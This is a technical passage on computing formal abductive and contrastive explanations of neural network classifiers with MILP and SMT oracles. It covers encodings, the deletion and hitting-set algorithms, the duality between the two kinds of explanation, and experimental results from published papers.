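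Ignatiev and colleagues chose indicator constraints because they spare the modeller from computing bounds. The solver must still either convert them into big-M constraints using its own bounds or handle them during its search, and Fischetti and Jo warn that indicator constraints tend to produce very hard problems. *Dealing with big-M constraints*, from the documentation of the widely used MILP solver Gurobi, calls big-M constraints "a regular source of instability" and notes that indicators may be more accurate but often require more computation. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that big-M is still the most popular choice for ReLU networks.

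### Stating that another class wins

Many classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns the scores o₁, …, oₖ into probabilities by dividing each exp(oᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. No finite set of linear constraints expresses this exactly. Ignatiev and colleagues leave softmax out because it does not change which class scores highest. The exponential function preserves order, and all classes share the same denominator. This argument does not apply if the user wants to explain a probability instead of a class. The condition "class 1 has a probability of at least 90%" is still linear with two classes, where it becomes o₁ − o₂ ≥ ln 9, but not with three or more.

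The query also needs ¬E, the statement that the predicted class c does not win. With two classes, this is one inequality between two scores. With k classes, it is an "or" of k − 1 inequalities, but all the constraints in a MILP must hold together. One option is to run a separate query for each rival class. The set of features is then sufficient if none of the queries has a solution. Another is to add a binary variable qⱼ for each rival, with the constraints qⱼ = 1 → oⱼ ≥ o_c and Σqⱼ ≥ 1. Tjeng and colleagues instead encode the maximum of the rival scores. They first discard any class whose score has an upper bound below the lower bound of another class's score, which removed 6.6 classes on average for one network that classifies the ten digits.

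The choice between ≥ and > can change the explanation. Suppose the inputs of the example layer range only from 0 to 2. Class 1 then never has the higher score, since that would require x₁ > 2x₂ + 2, but at (2, 0) both scores are 3. If the query uses y₁ > y₂, it has no solution, and the empty set is sufficient for class 2. If it uses y₁ ≥ y₂, the solver returns (2, 0), and the explanation must contain at least one feature. The correct choice depends on how the classifier breaks ties. NumPy's argmax function returns the index of the first maximum, so it would assign (2, 0) to class 1, and ≥ would be correct.

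Published encodings differ on whether a tie counts as a counterexample. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) and *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) require the predicted class to score strictly higher than all others, so a tie counts. Tjeng and colleagues require the rival to score strictly higher, so a tie does not count. If the tie rule is unknown, oⱼ ≥ o_c is the safer condition for abductive explanations, because it may keep an unnecessary feature but cannot drop a necessary one. If the classifier breaks ties by choosing the first maximum, the exact condition is oⱼ ≥ o_c for classes listed before c and oⱼ > o_c for those after it. MILP solvers do not handle strict inequalities, so the second condition must be written as oⱼ ≥ o_c + ε for some small ε, which misses any rival that wins by less than ε.

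Applying ReLU to the output layer can create many more ties, because it turns all negative scores into 0. The worked layer avoids this only because y₂ is always at least 1. Tjeng and colleagues, like many others, leave ReLU off the last layer.

### Faults in the encoding and how to find them

A common mistake is to leave out the input bounds. If x₂ is fixed at 1 in the worked layer, class 1 can win only when x₁ > 4, which is outside the domain. Without the upper bound on x₁, the solver may return (5, 1), where the scores are 8 and 7, and the procedure would then keep a feature because of an input that cannot occur. Another mistake is to give the bounds in the wrong units, for example by entering ages in years when the network was trained on ages rescaled to between 0 and 1.

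Categorical features need their own constraints. A colour with three possible values usually enters the network as three inputs, exactly one of which is 1 (a "one-hot" code). The encoding must constrain each input to be 0 or 1 and their sum to be 1. Otherwise the solver may return an object that is both red and blue, or half red. The explanation procedure should also fix or free the three inputs together, since they represent one feature.

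An encoding that omits domain constraints allows impossible inputs, so an abductive explanation remains sufficient but may contain features it does not need. The problem is worse for contrastive explanations, because the only input that shows a change of class may be impossible.

Solvers also accept small violations of the constraints. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a constraint may by default be off by 10⁻⁶, and an integer variable may miss a whole number by 10⁻⁵. An ε below 10⁻⁶ therefore does not exclude ties. Large bounds make the problem worse. If u = 1,000,000 in the constraint y ≤ u(1 − z), the solver accepts z = 0.99999 as 1, and a neuron that should be off can output 10. *Integrality Focus*, in the documentation of the optimisation package AIMMS, calls this effect "trickle flow". It is a realistic danger in deep networks, where interval bounds grow exponentially.

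Running the model on a reported solution shows whether that solution is spurious, but this check does not catch a false report that no solution exists. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports preliminary experiments in which several leading neural-network verifiers gave unsound results because of rounding.

To test the encoding, one can fix x at a test input and have the solver minimise and then maximise each output. Because a fixed input determines every output, both values should match the model's own output up to the tolerance. This test finds swapped weights, forgotten biases and bounds that are too tight. Gurobi's package for adding trained models to optimisation problems has a function that computes the difference between the model's prediction and the output values in the solver's solution.

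Some faults show up only on certain test inputs. The wrong bound u = 3 from the earlier example affects only inputs with y₁ > 3, which make up one ninth of the domain. Twenty random inputs would all miss it about 9% of the time, whereas testing the corner (3, 0) is enough to expose it. Valid inputs can never reveal a missing domain constraint, because they satisfy it anyway. Finding that fault requires fixing an impossible input, such as x₁ = 5 or a colour that is both red and blue, and checking that the solver finds no solution.

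### Making the queries faster

Two papers from 2026, by overlapping teams at the Federal Institute of Ceará in Brazil, speed up the 2019 procedure by simplifying the constraints for each query. Both techniques still guarantee a sufficient and irreducible explanation.

Gomes and colleagues run interval arithmetic before each solver call, with the fixed features at their values and the others at their full ranges. If the predicted class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound, the set of fixed features is sufficient and the solver is not needed. In the worked layer, fixing x₁ = 1 and freeing x₂ puts y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 2 and 5, so fixing x₁ is sufficient. Fixing x₂ = 1 and freeing x₁ gives 0 to 4 for y₁ and 2 to 5 for y₂. These ranges overlap, so the test is inconclusive, even though class 2 always wins. The intervals don't reflect that a larger x₁ raises both scores.

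In such cases, the query goes to the solver with the tighter bounds and without binary variables for the neurons that have become stable. This removed between 32% and 68% of the binary variables, depending on the network.

Queiroz and colleagues slice the input domain by halving the ranges of one to three randomly chosen features, which gives two to eight smaller domains. A set of features is sufficient on the whole domain exactly when it is sufficient on every piece, so a counterexample in one piece shows that the set is not sufficient. Slicing helps because the bounds are tighter within each piece. In their example, a neuron computes −x₁ + 2x₂, with x₁ between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5, so its value ranges from −0.3 to 0.8. On the half where x₂ ≥ 0.35, the value is never negative, so the encoding no longer needs the neuron's binary variable.

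The table shows some of the best and worst results. Times are totals over all the instances explained.

| Technique | Dataset | Layers × neurons per layer | Original time (s) | New time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Digits | 6 × 12 | 3,505 | 376 |
| Bound propagation | MNIST | 6 × 8 | 9,171 | 2,513 |
| Bound propagation | MNIST | 4 × 8 | 1,456 | 2,444 |
| Bound propagation | Sonar | 6 × 8 | 17 | 32 |
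| Three slices | Heart-Statlog | 4 × 16 | 3,318 | 1,974 |
| Three slices | Australian | 4 × 16 | 6,156 | 3,867 |
| Three slices | Hepatitis | 4 × 16 | 463 | 626 |
| Three slices | Auto | 4 × 16 | 387 | 460 |

Bound propagation was slower on eight of the 14 networks, generally those that the original procedure already handled fairly quickly. On the larger MNIST network in the table, solver time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13. Nearly all of the remaining 2,513 seconds must have gone into other work, such as propagating bounds and rewriting constraints, so a more efficient implementation could reduce the time further.

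Slicing is less predictable. It gave no speedup on any of the five datasets when the network had two hidden layers. Queiroz and colleagues link the gains in deeper networks to the removal of binary variables, but the evidence is mixed. Three slices removed 23% of these variables on Australian and only 5% on Heart-Statlog, where the time saving was slightly larger. On Auto with three hidden layers, one slice cut the time by 13% and two slices raised it by 22%, although neither removed any binary variables. Part of the variation may come from the random choice of features and from the solver's search. The networks in both papers are also small, each with fewer than 100 hidden neurons.

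### Activations other than ReLU

A MILP encoding can represent any function made of finitely many straight pieces exactly on a bounded domain, given enough binary variables. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant α instead of replacing them with 0, needs no more binary variables than ReLU. The split stays the same, and the output becomes y − αs. Clipped ReLU, which is ReLU capped at a maximum, has three pieces, and Plate and colleagues encode it with two binary variables per neuron. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, takes one binary variable per value to mark the largest. Convolution, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, as is batch normalisation after training, so none of them needs binary variables.

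Smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh have no exact encoding of this kind. If a sigmoid appears only at the output of a two-class network, the encoding can omit it, as with softmax, because the probability is above 50% exactly when the score is positive. In hidden layers, the usual solution is the safe compromise described earlier, which encloses the curve between linear bounds. Splitting the curve into more segments tightens the bounds but requires more binary variables.

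## Computing one explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues compute an irreducible explanation with a loop of a few lines that chooses each query to the oracle. The oracle's entailment checks are the computationally hard part.

### The deletion algorithm

The algorithm takes an encoding F, an instance (v, c) and an order in which to test the features.

1. Let S be the set of all features.
2. Take the next feature i in the order and ask the oracle whether S∖{i} is sufficient.
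3. If it is, remove i from S. If the oracle returns a counterexample, keep i.
4. After the last feature, return S.

The returned set is sufficient because S is sufficient at the start and the algorithm removes a feature only after the oracle confirms that the remaining set is sufficient.

Irreducibility follows from monotonicity. Let i be any feature in the returned set R, and let T be the value of S when the algorithm tested i. The algorithm never adds features, so T contains R. It kept i, so some counterexample x agrees with the instance on T∖{i}. Then x also agrees with the instance on its subset R∖{i}, so R∖{i} is not sufficient. Every proper subset of R lies inside R∖{i} for some i in R, so no proper subset of R is sufficient.

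A single pass is therefore enough, with one oracle call per feature. The proof does not depend on which model or solver is used, so the loop works for any classifier with an encoding and a sound and complete oracle.

The counterexamples are worth storing because anyone can use them to confirm that the explanation is irreducible by running the model, without a solver. An explanation with k features has k counterexamples, one for each feature. Each matches the instance on the other k − 1 features but receives a different class. Rechecking sufficiency takes one solver query about the final set.

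If the algorithm kept some features only because the oracle ran out of time, a second pass with a longer time limit needs to retest only those features. The other kept features already have counterexamples, which remain valid as the set shrinks.

The loop can also start from any smaller set that is sufficient, as Marques-Silva notes. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest using this to check and shorten the output of heuristic tools. For example, one query can check whether the features in an Anchors rule are sufficient at the instance's values. If they are, the loop removes any that are unnecessary.

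### A run on the two-neuron network

The two-neuron network from the previous section has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 3 and predicts class 2 at the instance (1, 1). Class 1 has the higher score only when x₁ > 2x₂ + 2. The table shows the algorithm's queries in both possible orders.

| Order | Feature tested | Still fixed | Condition for class 1 | Oracle's answer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
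| x₁, x₂ | x₁ | x₂ = 1 | x₁ > 4 | no solution | free x₁ |
| x₁, x₂ | x₂ | nothing | x₁ > 2x₂ + 2 | (3, 0) | keep x₂ |
| x₂, x₁ | x₂ | x₁ = 1 | x₂ < −½ | no solution | free x₂ |
| x₂, x₁ | x₁ | nothing | x₁ > 2x₂ + 2 | (3, 0) | keep x₁ |

The first order returns {x₂} and the second returns {x₁}. Both explanations are correct because fixing either input at 1 guarantees class 2, and the predicted class can change only if both inputs change.

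The same loop finds a contrastive explanation if it starts with all features free, tries fixing each one again in turn, and keeps it fixed only if a counterexample remains. Here, fixing either input at 1 removes every counterexample, so both must stay free, and the only contrastive explanation is {x₁, x₂}.

### The link to minimal unsatisfiable subsets

The deletion algorithm is also a standard way to find a minimal unsatisfiable subset, with the fixed values as the soft constraints. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) calls this loop "shrink", the term used in research on these subsets.

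*The Sets of Power* (2024) credits the loop to Bakker and colleagues (1993). *New Polynomial Classes for Logic-Based Abduction* (2011) credits a version for abduction to Selman and Levesque (1990), and adds that the result can depend on the order but is always irreducible. The 2019 paper's contribution was to connect the loop to an encoding of a machine-learning model.

Both tasks are instances of a more general problem, which *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) defines as finding a minimal subset that satisfies a monotone condition.

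In *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, Rodler (2020) gives two requirements for an algorithm that works on every problem of this kind. It must treat the test of the condition as a black box that returns yes or no, and it must not rely on techniques specific to one problem. Deletion meets both requirements, unlike some faster methods, such as those that use a theorem prover's record of which statements it needed to derive a contradiction. An explanation procedure could use such a record to free, in one step, every feature whose value played no part in the contradiction, but it would then work only with solvers that provide this record.

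### When testing features in groups saves calls

Deletion makes m calls for m features, even if one feature turns out to be enough. Dichotomic search is designed to make fewer calls. It arranges the features in a list and finds the shortest initial segment that is sufficient. The last feature of this segment, called a transition feature, belongs in the explanation because the segment is not sufficient without it. The search discards everything after the segment, fixes the transition feature, and repeats the process on the rest of the segment until the transition features it has found are sufficient on their own.

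Monotonicity allows a binary search for the end of the segment, which takes about log₂ m calls. An explanation with k features takes roughly k × log₂ m calls, so dichotomic search needs fewer calls than deletion only if k is below about m / log₂ m. For an image with 784 pixels, each transition feature takes about ten calls, so k would have to be below about 80. Explanations of such images in the 2019 experiments averaged about 500 pixels, so dichotomic search would have needed several thousand calls.

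Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, note that an earlier implementation of dichotomic search always needed more calls than there were features. They attribute this to the search restarting after every transition feature. Their binary search tries to free half of the features with one call. If that fails, it splits that half and tries again with the smaller groups. It returns the same explanation as deletion if both process the features in the same order.

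This method saves the most calls when long runs of neighbouring features in the order are unnecessary. If only the last of 1,024 features matters, it needs 20 calls instead of 1,024. It can also need more calls, as in a small model where all eight features matter and it needs 11 calls instead of eight.

QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, also splits the features in half. Rodler gives an example with eight elements and two minimal sets, {3, 4, 7} and {4, 5, 8}. QuickXplain finds {3, 4, 7} after nine tests, whereas deletion would need eight. The table compares the extreme cases, using Wu and colleagues' versions of binary search and QuickXplain.

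| Method | Calls if no feature is needed | Calls if all m features are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | m | m |
| Binary search | 2 | about 1.5m |
| QuickXplain | ⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 | 2(m − 1) |

Wu and colleagues measured how much time binary search saves on image classifiers, using explanations guaranteed only for small changes to the image. On a convolutional network for handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 106 of 784 pixels, and binary search cut the average time from 399 to 46 seconds. On a fully connected network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, the explanations averaged 589 of 1,024 pixels, and the average time fell only from 358 to 292 seconds. Explanation size is not the only factor, since a convolutional network for the same photographs had even larger explanations and binary search still more than halved the time.

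With parallel hardware, the waiting time can fall even if the number of calls rises. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) describes a dichotomic search that queries several groups of features at the same time.

### The 2019 experiments

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the deletion algorithm on 12 tabular datasets from two public collections, each with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 samples. For each dataset, they trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons and an accuracy of at least 92%. They tried to explain the prediction for every sample, with a limit of 30 minutes per dataset on a laptop. The MILP oracle was CPLEX, a commercial solver from IBM. The SMT oracle was Yices2, the best of four SMT solvers in preliminary tests.

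The explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average. Dataset averages ranged from 28.5% for congressional votes to about 87% for types of glass. One explanation in the "australian" dataset contained only one of 14 features, while some explanations in other datasets contained every feature. The table shows the results for seven of the datasets, with times in seconds per explanation.

| Dataset | Features | Average size | SMT average | SMT longest | MILP average | MILP longest |
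|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 14 | 8.79 | 1.38 | 17.00 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
| backache | 32 | 19.28 | 5.08 | 22.21 | 0.85 | 2.75 |
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 3.32 | 60.74 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | not finished | not finished | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 0.18 | 3.26 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

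The MILP solver's advantage over the SMT solver was on hard cases. It never took more than three seconds to compute an explanation, whereas the SMT solver took up to a minute. But the SMT solver was faster on average on heart-statlog and voting, and on all 11 datasets that both solvers finished, its quickest explanation took no longer than the MILP solver's quickest. Ignatiev and colleagues' claim that the MILP oracle "consistently outperforms its SMT rival" is therefore too strong.

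The difference was larger on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The networks again had a single small hidden layer and only distinguished two digits, such as 1 and 3. With the MILP oracle, an explanation took about 53 seconds on average, or roughly 0.07 seconds for each of the 784 queries. The SMT solvers did not produce any explanation within an hour. The explanations contained 64% of the pixels on average.

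Ignatiev and colleagues' comparison with Shih and colleagues does not show that the newer method finds shorter explanations, because the two methods were applied to different models. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the congressional votes and explained the member of Congress whom Shih and colleagues had used as an example. Their explanations had three to five votes, compared with nine for the Bayesian network, and they presented this as an improvement on the state of the art. The size of an explanation depends on the model, so the smaller explanations are evidence about how the networks classify this person.

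In *Comparing Neural Network Encodings for Logic-based Explainability*, Carvalho, Oliveira and Rocha (2025) ran the deletion algorithm on datasets with the same names, using networks with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. With the 2019 encoding and CPLEX, the average time per explanation ranged from 0.25 to 11.4 seconds. The slowest was backache, which had taken 0.85 seconds in 2019. The comparison is rough because the machines and networks differ, but a second layer can evidently make queries much harder.

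### How the order changes the explanation

Deletion tends to keep the features it tests last. At the start, almost every other feature is still fixed, so freeing one more seldom allows a counterexample. Near the end, many features are free, so counterexamples are easier to find.

Ignatiev and colleagues first tested the pixels of MNIST images from the top left corner to the bottom right. The resulting explanations for a 1 and a 3 kept the bottom part of the image and dropped the top. The researchers acknowledge that such an explanation, though logically correct, gives a reader little idea of why the network chose that digit.

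They then tested the pixels farthest from the centre first, which left an explanation concentrated around the middle of the image. In a third version, they tested dark pixels first to keep the light ones, which form the digit's strokes. Every version used the same network and images, and all the explanations were irreducible.

None of the explanations for the 1 followed the digit's shape exactly. Ignatiev and colleagues explain that the area of a 1 often lies inside the area of some 3. The explanation therefore has to include dark pixels outside the 1 that rule out a 3.

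The order in which features are tested determines which abductive explanation is found, and every explanation of the prediction can be found with some order. To obtain a particular explanation A, the algorithm tests the features outside A first. It removes all of them, because each removal leaves a set that still contains A and is therefore sufficient. Only A remains, and none of its features can be removed because A is irreducible.

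The order of the features can also affect the size of the explanation. For the classifier x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) at (1,1,1), the two orders that begin with feature 1 return {2,3}, and the other four return {1}.

### Choosing an order

A fixed order, such as left to right, needs no extra computation and is easy to reproduce. But its bias towards certain features is arbitrary, and the explanations are often larger than necessary. In experiments on MNIST, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* found that testing pixels in their original order gave larger explanations than ordering them by sensitivity or by Shapley values.

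To suit the reader's preferences, the algorithm can test the least welcome features first. A bank that wants to explain a rejection using only income, debt and payment history should test all other features before these three. If an explanation using only the preferred features exists, the algorithm will return one, because it can remove everything else. If any other feature remains, no such explanation exists. This also helps with auditing, because a feature tested first, such as the applicant's sex, remains only if every explanation contains it.

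The drawback is that the result partly reflects the preference. An explanation of central pixels proves that those pixels are enough, but not that the network relies more on the centre of the image than on the edges, since the order favoured the centre.

A sensitivity order starts with the features that affect the output least, to keep the explanation small. The verification tool VeriX, from 2023, changes one pixel at a time and measures the effect on the network's confidence. Wu and colleagues instead let one pixel vary over its permitted range and compute a guaranteed lower bound on the predicted class's score. They first test the pixels with the highest bounds. This reduced the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels on a convolutional network for traffic signs, but only from 106 to 101 on one for handwritten digits.

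Measuring one feature at a time misses interactions. In the Boolean example, changing any single feature of (1,1,1) leaves the class at 1. All three features therefore look equally unimportant, so ranking them does not reveal that testing feature 1 first leads to the longer explanation. Shapley values account for combinations and rank feature 1 highest here, but they take more computation.

*FAME* (2026) objects that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features are important, which is what the explanation should reveal. The paper proposes a method that needs no order. The objection is fair as a comment on efficiency. A poor order may give a larger explanation or a longer running time, but the result is still guaranteed to be sufficient and irreducible.

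No ranking is best in every case. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) compares several on image classifiers. The ranking from Wu and colleagues' tool gave smaller explanations on MNIST, while another was slightly better on CIFAR-10 for one of the larger networks. If queries are fast, a user can reasonably run the algorithm with two or three rankings and keep the explanation that is shortest or easiest to read. Finding the smallest explanation requires a different algorithm that takes much more computation.

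### Choosing an oracle

The form of the constraints usually narrows the choice of solver. A SAT solver is the natural option if all the constraints are propositional. For a small ReLU network with numerical inputs, MILP is a good starting point, given its results on the harder cases in 2019. An SMT solver is worth trying if the model has few numerical parts and many logical conditions, or if rounding matters. SMT solvers for linear arithmetic generally use exact fractions, which avoids the tolerances of MILP solvers.

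One can also run the whole search with a MILP solver and then check the final set with a single SMT query. That check is a much smaller task than running the full algorithm with SMT, though even one query may be too hard on a larger network.

Deletion makes exactly one call per feature, so the total time can be estimated as the number of features multiplied by the average time per query. The first few queries are a poor sample, since nearly all the features are still fixed. Queries with about half of the features free are a better sample, and it is useful to record the longest time as well as the average. In the 2019 results, the SMT solver's averages on glass and heart-statlog were close to the MILP solver's, but its longest times were several times higher.

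The choice between indicator and big-M constraints matters less. Carvalho and colleagues found similar explanation times for both on networks with two hidden layers. Big-M constraints were up to 18% faster to set up, including the time for computing bounds, but setup took only about three to seven seconds with either encoding and happens once per model, so the saving is negligible when explaining hundreds of predictions. On networks with one hidden layer, big-M constraints also sped up computing the explanations, by 8% to 41% on the voting dataset.

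For a classifier with many classes, it helps to query the rival classes separately, starting with the one with the highest score at the instance. If a counterexample exists, it often belongs to one of the likeliest rivals, and finding it makes the remaining queries unnecessary. This change alone cut Wu and colleagues' average time on the convolutional traffic-sign network from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds, with explanations of the same size. For networks with thousands of neurons, a dedicated neural-network verifier is usually a better oracle than a general-purpose solver.

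## Smallest explanations, all explanations and counterfactuals

Deletion finds one irreducible explanation, and the order of the features determines which one. Other procedures, most of which rely on hitting sets, can use the same encoding and oracle to find a smallest explanation, list every explanation of a prediction, identify the features that matter to it, or find a change that guarantees another class.

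### Hitting sets

A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if no proper subset is a hitting set. For example, the sets {1,2} and {1,3} have two minimal hitting sets, {1} and {2,3}, but only {1} has the fewest elements possible.

For any input x whose class differs from that of the instance v, let D(x) be the set of features on which x and v differ. If a set S contains no feature from D(x), then x agrees with v on S, so x is a counterexample to the sufficiency of S. If S contains at least one feature from D(x), fixing the features in S to their values in v excludes x. So S is sufficient exactly when it hits D(x) for every input x of another class, and a smallest explanation is a smallest hitting set of these sets.

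### An algorithm for a smallest explanation

There are usually far too many difference sets to list. The algorithm that Ignatiev and colleagues gave in 2019, adapted from earlier work on propositional abduction, collects them only as it needs them:

1. Start with an empty collection Γ of difference sets.
2. Compute a smallest hitting set h of Γ. In the first round, h is empty.
3. Ask the oracle whether h is sufficient. If it is, return h.
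4. Otherwise, take the oracle's counterexample x, add D(x) to Γ and return to step 2.

Every sufficient set hits all the sets in Γ, so none can be smaller than h. If h is sufficient, it is a smallest explanation. If it is not, the algorithm adds a set that h does not hit, so it never picks h again. Since there are only finitely many sets of features, the algorithm terminates.

For the classifier x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) at (1,1,1), deletion in the order 1, 2, 3 returns {2,3}, although {1} is a smaller explanation. The table shows a run of the hitting-set algorithm on the same prediction.

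| Round | Sets in Γ | Candidate h | Counterexample | Set added to Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | {} | (0,0,0) | {1,2,3} |
| 2 | {1,2,3} | {2} | (0,1,0) | {1,3} |
| 3 | {1,2,3}, {1,3} | {3} | (0,0,1) | {1,2} |
| 4 | {1,2,3}, {1,3}, {1,2} | {1} | none | return {1} |

In round 2, the sets {1}, {2} and {3} tie as smallest hitting sets. If the algorithm had picked {1}, it would have finished after two calls to the oracle.

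Computing h is itself NP-hard, but it involves only sets of feature numbers, and the model is used only in step 3. Ignatiev and colleagues computed h with a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver, which satisfies all the hard constraints and as many of the soft ones as possible. Each set in Γ gives a hard constraint that h contain at least one of its features, and each feature gives a soft constraint that h leave it out.

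### The cost of the smallest size

A set S of features is sufficient if every input that agrees with the instance on S has the same class as the instance. Deciding whether there is a sufficient set with at most k features is a problem of the form "there is a choice such that for every response a simple condition holds". Problems of this form make up the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, while problems in NP lack the "for every" part. Finding a smallest explanation is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, so no algorithm can always find one with a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are wrong.

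The hitting-set algorithm can need exponentially many calls. Suppose a classifier with 20 Boolean features outputs 1 when at least 11 of them are 1, and all 20 are 1 in the instance. Any 11 features form an abductive explanation, so deletion finds a smallest one in 20 calls. The hitting-set algorithm must first rule out all 184,756 sets of ten features. A counterexample has at most ten features at 1, so it rules out at most one of these sets. The algorithm therefore makes more than 184,000 calls to find an explanation of the same size.

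In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues ran both algorithms on their 12 tabular datasets, allowing 1,800 seconds per dataset to explain all its predictions. The search for smallest explanations did not finish on three of them (australian, auto and backache), even with the MILP solver. With the SMT solver, it also did not finish on cleve and cleveland. The table shows averages with the MILP solver for six of the other nine datasets, with times in seconds per explanation.

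| Dataset | Features | Size, deletion | Size, smallest | Time, deletion | Time, smallest | Longest time, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 | 39.06 |
| cleveland | 13 | 9.23 | 8.92 | 0.34 | 2.03 | 12.25 |
| glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 2.48 |
| heart-statlog | 13 | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 8.12 |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 | 22.23 |
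| voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.77 |

The smallest explanations contained 52.6% of the features on average over the nine datasets, compared with about 58% for deletion. Deletion's published average of 60.5% covers all 12 datasets, so comparing it with 52.6% exaggerates the difference. The smallest explanations were shorter by less than one feature on six datasets and by about two features on hepatitis, where the search took almost 50 times as long. For images of handwritten digits, no search for a smallest explanation finished within an hour. Ignatiev and colleagues call the overall advantage "questionable", and their results support that judgment. For a single contested decision on a small model, though, waiting up to 40 seconds for the shortest possible explanation may be reasonable.

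### The duality between abductive and contrastive explanations

Many of the difference sets D(x) contain smaller difference sets. The subset-minimal ones are the contrastive explanations, and they determine all the abductive explanations. The two kinds are dual, in that the explanations of each kind are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the explanations of the other kind.

The proof needs only monotonicity and the fact that changing the features in Y can alter the prediction exactly when the remaining features, N∖Y, do not form a sufficient set.

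If S fails to hit some contrastive explanation Y, then S is a subset of N∖Y, which is not sufficient, so S is not sufficient either. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, then changing the features outside S can alter the prediction, so those features include a contrastive explanation that S does not hit. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the irreducible sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets.

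For the other direction, changing Y can alter the prediction exactly when N∖Y is not sufficient, that is, when N∖Y contains no abductive explanation. This happens exactly when Y hits every abductive explanation. The contrastive explanations are the irreducible sets Y with this property, which completes the proof.

In *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2020), Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues derived the duality from Raymond Reiter's 1980s theorem about diagnosing faulty systems. In Reiter's setting, a conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would explain the system's behavior. Conflicts correspond to abductive explanations and diagnoses to contrastive ones.

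The duality does not hold for changes that must lead to a particular class. Suppose that an instance has two Boolean features, both 0. Changing only the first gives class b, and changing the second gives class c whatever the value of the first. The only abductive explanation is {1,2}. The only irreducible change that leads to class b is {1}. Its minimal hitting set is also {1}, which is not sufficient for the original class because changing the second feature still gives class c.

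### Listing every explanation

A user who dislikes one explanation can ask for another, and an auditor may want them all. Contrastive explanations are easy to list. After finding one, the procedure adds a constraint that at least one of its features stay fixed, and then searches again. There is no known way to list abductive explanations directly. One could list all the contrastive explanations and then compute their minimal hitting sets, but there may be exponentially many contrastive explanations, in which case the user would never see an abductive one.

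The usual solution, often called MARCO after an algorithm for listing minimal unsatisfiable subsets, finds both kinds in one loop. Marques-Silva describes a version that uses a SAT solver to keep track of which sets of features remain unexplored:

1. Ask the SAT solver for an unexplored way to divide the features into fixed and free ones. If there is none, stop.
2. Ask the oracle whether the fixed features form a sufficient set.
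3. If they do, reduce them to an abductive explanation by deletion. From then on, require at least one of its features to be free.
4. If they do not, reduce the free features to a contrastive explanation. From then on, require at least one of its features to be fixed.
5. Return to step 1.

| Round | Fixed features | Sufficient? | Explanation found | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | contrastive {1,3} | fix 1 or 3 |
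| 2 | {3} | no | contrastive {1,2} | fix 1 or 2 |
| 3 | {1} | yes | abductive {1} | free 1 |
| 4 | {2,3} | yes | abductive {2,3} | free 2 or 3 |
| 5 | no division left | | | stop |

This run again uses x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃) at (1,1,1). After round 4, feature 1 must be free. The first two requirements then force features 2 and 3 to be fixed, which contradicts the last requirement.

The loop finds every abductive explanation. Suppose A is one. When the loop stops, fixing exactly the features in A must break some requirement. That requirement cannot come from a contrastive explanation, because A hits every contrastive explanation. So it comes from an abductive explanation contained in A, which can only be A itself. The same argument shows that the loop finds every contrastive explanation. The number of rounds is one more than the total number of explanations, so the loop is practical only when there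 are few enough of them. The 20-feature majority classifier has 167,960 abductive explanations for a single prediction.

Real predictions can have far fewer explanations. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every explanation of every prediction they considered on six datasets. They used an SMT solver as the oracle and explained boosted trees (ensembles of small decision trees whose scores add up) with 50 trees per class, each of depth 3. The table shows averages per prediction.

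| Dataset | Predictions | Abductive | Contrastive | Abductive size | Contrastive size | Oracle calls | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 88 | 1.4 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 16 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 157 | 1.0 |
| Compas | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 27 | 0.1 |
| German | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 748 | 16.9 |
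| Spambase | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 75 | 2.9 |

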